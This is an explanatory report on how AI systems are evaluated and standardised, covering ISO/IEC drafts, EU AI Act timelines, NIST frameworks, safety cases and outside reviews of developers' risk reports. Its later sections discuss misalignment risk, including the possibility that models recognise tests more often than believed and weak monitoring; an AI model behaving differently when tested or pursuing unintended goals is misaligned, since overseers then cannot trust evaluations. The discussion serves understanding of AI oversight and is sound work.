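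The parts on accuracy and robustness have changed during drafting. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, lists a combined draft called "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness", on which comments closed in January 2026. By July, Part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's overview of the main drafts, had no general part on accuracy or robustness. Germany's standards body, DIN, then listed two new projects with a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 4, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers accuracy, and Part 5, listed on a matching DIN page, covers robustness.

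StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector". In StandICT.eu's undated appeal *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the drafters wrote that they were "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company can therefore gain a legal presumption that its quality management is adequate, but not yet that its system is accurate.

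A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, so the Act will take full effect only in 2028, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows. That still leaves just under 16 months between the start of the new projects and the first deadline, while the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In the meantime, companies can use non-binding guidance such as the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, although it cites the combined draft under a number now assigned to transparency.

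### Extending the software standards

SC 42 is building on existing standards. Its testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, began by applying a general software testing standard to AI, and later parts add methods for learned models.

iTeh's draft *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 Artificial intelligence* covers verification and validation by means other than testing: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It takes its definitions of requirements and system specifications from older engineering standards, but says only that "some AI systems" can be verified against specifications. It also notes that consistent behaviour is not always desirable in a changing environment. Its annexes cover newer subjects, including how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

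Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Part 8 applies red teaming and other methods to systems that turn text prompts into text, such as chatbots and programs that summarize documents or write code. BSI's proposal for Part 8, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, argues that Parts 2 and 3 are too general for these systems, whose output is "less bounded and predictable". It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, excluding tampering with training data. It also promises a link to benchmarking, which, unlike red teaming, has a target or criterion set in advance.

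Part 8 is at an early stage, and ISO listed it as a newly registered project in mid-2026. Singapore proposed the standard and promoted it at SC 42's meeting in April. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that ISO standards usually go through several years of review and voting.

The best argument for extending the old framework is that it has always allowed additions. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, points out that the SQuaRE series lets evaluators define new characteristics and measures for a new technology. Trenta also compared the ISO approach with HELM, a Stanford project that scored 36 language models on 57 measures in 42 scenarios, and found that HELM complied with ISO's quality standards although its creators hadn't aimed for this. If Trenta is right, language model evaluators could adopt the standards without giving up their own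 methods.

But a buyer learns little from a standard that people can meet by accident. Trenta also found that Papers with Code, a website that ranked models by their published benchmark results, complied even though its simplified test environment could not represent real use. Trenta concludes that it is "always possible" to define a quality model and a set of measures. A vendor could therefore choose measures that make its product look good and still follow the ISO approach.

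Researchers who have tried to use the AI quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, often find it incomplete. In *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) narrowed 3,628 records from five databases to 33 studies. In 13 of these, the main problem was that existing quality models were too limited. Criticisms of ISO/IEC 25059 in individual studies were that it adds too few AI-specific attributes, lacks metrics and thresholds, has no test methods for the characteristics it proposes, and doesn't cover all the requirements of the AI Act.

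Some of this criticism is a little unfair. ISO/IEC puts the measures in a companion document, and the SQuaRE standards leave out pass levels on purpose. Researchers proposing a new quality model also have a reason to find fault with the old one. The 33 studies published since 2020 are weak evidence about today's language models because most of them are about machine learning in general.

Critics of the old criteria have mostly proposed adding to them. One group added more than 30 attributes and a new heading called "humanity", and another added 35 attributes for safety-critical systems. Hamdani and colleagues found that much of this work was conceptual or at an early stage, and that only two of the 33 studies contributed a tool. Adding criteria also doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a particular answer, such as one about Portuguese tax, is correct.

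### Borrowing from safety-critical engineering

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University commented on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks. They urged NIST to treat reliability as a theme throughout the guidance and to borrow more from industries in which failures can kill people. They argued that standards in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control have turned the trustworthiness vocabulary NIST already uses into mature working practice, and that drawing on these standards could speed up the development of guidelines for evaluating AI.

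The comment's proposal includes the twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. The Princeton researchers also want decisions about deploying AI to be informed by thresholds like those in aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious the system's failure would be. They also want structured incident reports, modelled on those that aviation staff submit anonymously to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

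An employer could apply graded targets to its payslip adviser. The rates below are only illustrative, and the last column uses the rule of three.

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Runs needed without this failure |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is hard to understand | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| The adviser misstates an amount | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| It tells an employee to ignore a tax bill | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
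| It reveals a colleague's salary | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single accuracy target would treat all four failures alike. With graded targets, the employer can accept some clumsy answers and spend most of its testing budget on the dangerous failures. Testing can't confirm that the adviser meets the last target, so safety engineers would try to remove the hazard instead. If the adviser can read only the records of the employee who is asking, it can't reveal anyone else's salary. Ordinary access-control software enforces that rule, and testers can check it with the same techniques they use on a payroll function.

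This works because the employer knows what its adviser is for and can list the ways it might do harm. The developer of a general-purpose model can do this for a few severe outcomes, such as help with a biological weapon, but not for everything customers might do with it.

The four industries did not arrive at consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as independently as the Princeton researchers suggest. The researchers take the agreement as strong evidence that these dimensions are fundamental, but ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, was adapted from IEC 61508, the process-control standard they also cite. All four industries also make equipment with specified functions, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a product without specified functions.

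Borrowed metrics also depend on a correct answer key. On the airline tasks, an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident whenever the key was wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Incident reporting similarly depends on someone noticing the incident. Pilots usually know when two aircraft have come too close, but an employee may never find out that the advice about Portugal was wrong.

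Some lessons from these industries transfer more easily because they concern companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. An outsider can apply them to any company that publishes a policy, whatever its models do, but the result is a judgment of the company's commitments, not of how its models behave.

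### Tailored evaluations

NIST has moved towards letting each organization design its own assessment. In 2025 it published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, which it planned to hand over to SC 42 through the US national committee. The outline proposed a general framework without technical detail because NIST thought the field was "developing too rapidly" for anything more specific.

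NIST's outline keeps much of the old vocabulary, including the ISO 9000 definitions of verification and validation, but drops the expectation that one procedure will suit every system. NIST says that validation requires a known use case. It treats testing as one of several evaluation methods, which also include user interviews. It warns that some requirements can't become testable criteria, and that the people who receive results will often have to accept probabilities.

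*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST released as a draft in August 2026, describes a four-stage method that starts with an organization's objectives and ends with a tailored assessment. The assessment uses "events" and "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. For the payslip adviser, an event might be a week in which 50 employees ask it real questions, a tool might be a program that compares the answers with payroll records, and a block might hold the data on correctness. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

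Tailoring an evaluation to a model's intended use is appealing because a benchmark of science questions is a poor guide to how well a model handles payslips. But tailoring requires knowledge that no single organization has. According to NIST's outline, a model's developer understands the model but probably doesn't know how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the developer's technical insight.

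### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong, what prevents it and why that is enough. A safety case, unlike a checklist, can combine test results, design features and operating rules, so the employer's access control and its 3,000 clean runs could support the same argument.

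OpenAI has adopted safety cases for its most advanced models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for these models continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

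Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case, though it isn't labelled as one. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. For each of these four claims individually, Anthropic says only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

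The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four arguments are. Suppose each had a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong in 0.8% of cases, but a shared weakness could bring that figure much closer to 30%. Software engineers had the same difficulty when separately written programs failed on the same inputs. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

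Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

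A reviewer with a pass-or-fail form would have recorded agreement and missed the disagreement about the reasons. That disagreement matters more for the next model, because an argument that relies on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, whereas one that relies on good safeguards might last longer. METR's review is good evidence that critics can test a written argument in ways they can't test a score. It is also evidence that a leading developer, with full access to its own models, could not yet make a convincing case on this point.

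Older industries have had bad safety cases too. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Someone who writes an argument to justify a decision already made can usually find supporting evidence.

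### Comparability or fit?

Part 8 and TEVV-Athlon have almost opposite aims. Part 8's supporters want consistent methods so that people can compare results between organizations and countries. NIST wants each organization to measure what matters for its own purposes. Comparable results are necessary for a company choosing among five models, but an employer checking one adviser before launch doesn't need them.

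Part 8 may improve comparability less than its supporters hope. According to the BSI proposal, it will not specify quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories might therefore both follow the standard, though one tried 50 prompts and the other 5,000. If neither saw a failure, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 6% and 0.06%. Trenta, who favours the ISO framework, also thinks benchmarks allow comparison only "locally", within a limited setting, because even products with the same task differ so much.

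SC 42 could test whether Part 8 is detailed enough for comparisons by having several laboratories apply a draft to the same model and measuring the spread of their results, as ISO 5725 prescribes for chemical methods. If the laboratories disagreed by ten points, the standard would need more detail.

A compromise is to standardize in layers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the model, and the planned European standards, which cover all sectors, don't go into that much detail. A general standard might require every provider to specify both. A standard for recruitment could then name the disturbances, such as a reformatted CV or a different first name, so that ranking systems would at least be tested against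 the same ones.

### How quickly can the criteria change?

Standards bodies revise their documents slowly. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for a new European standard from six years to four, and to clarify when it can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready. The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is due four years after the first. Companies revise their documents faster. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review in May, in which it anticipated changes to the report.

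How much the speed of standard-setting matters depends on what the standard contains. The ISO 9000 definition of validation is still usable, but numbers go out of date. Trenta praises ITU-T F.748.11, a 2020 standard for benchmarking AI processors, as the only one that gives both a test scenario and a target, which is 74.9% accuracy for one particular image network. A similar figure for language models would probably be obsolete before the standard was approved. SC 42 therefore has good reason to leave such numbers out, provided that someone else supplies them and keeps them current.

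NIST's record suggests that voluntary guidance can also be slow. Its guidance on benchmarks had been in draft for ten months by early December 2026.

### Who sets the threshold?

In aviation, a public authority sets the target and the manufacturer has to meet it. AI has no equivalent yet. Article 15 leaves the "appropriate level" open, Part 8 will leave out the numbers, and an organization that uses TEVV-Athlon chooses its own objectives. In practice, the company that makes or uses a system mostly decides how good it has to be.

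When a company writes a safety threshold, revises it and judges whether its own models have reached it, outsiders can disagree with the company but can't overrule it. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists changes to two thresholds in its safety policy since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

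Harmonised standards would move part of this decision to a committee, which has its own legitimacy problems. Companies have the most staff to send to such committees, and the public rarely sees the drafts. In late November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Choosing a threshold for ranking job applicants is partly a political decision because it settles how many people may lose an interview to a mistake. Statisticians can work out how many applicants to test, but their methods can't determine how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

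### Can an auditor check the result?

Auditors find procedures easiest to check. They can go through a quality management standard clause by clause and ask for each required record. A company can pass such an audit with an inaccurate system, so the audit gives reliable evidence about procedures but only indirect evidence about the product. The Act also lets providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. This makes clear clauses more important, because often no outside auditor will interpret vague ones.

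Graded reliability targets are harder to check, but an auditor who has the questions, transcripts and grading rules can still do it by regrading a sample of answers or repeating some of the runs. The Princeton researchers therefore want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating agent safety. On the airline tasks, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which nobody could have learned from the final scores.

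An auditor has to judge whether a safety case's argument is sound, and that judgment depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", but examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. For the November review, METR also had extensive access to other internal data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

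OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November 2026 with four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing on scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies grant this access voluntarily, and only to a few specialists. An employer that buys an applicant-ranking system from a small vendor has no comparable specialists to send, so it may find a modest standard with clear clauses more useful than a sophisticated argument it can't check.
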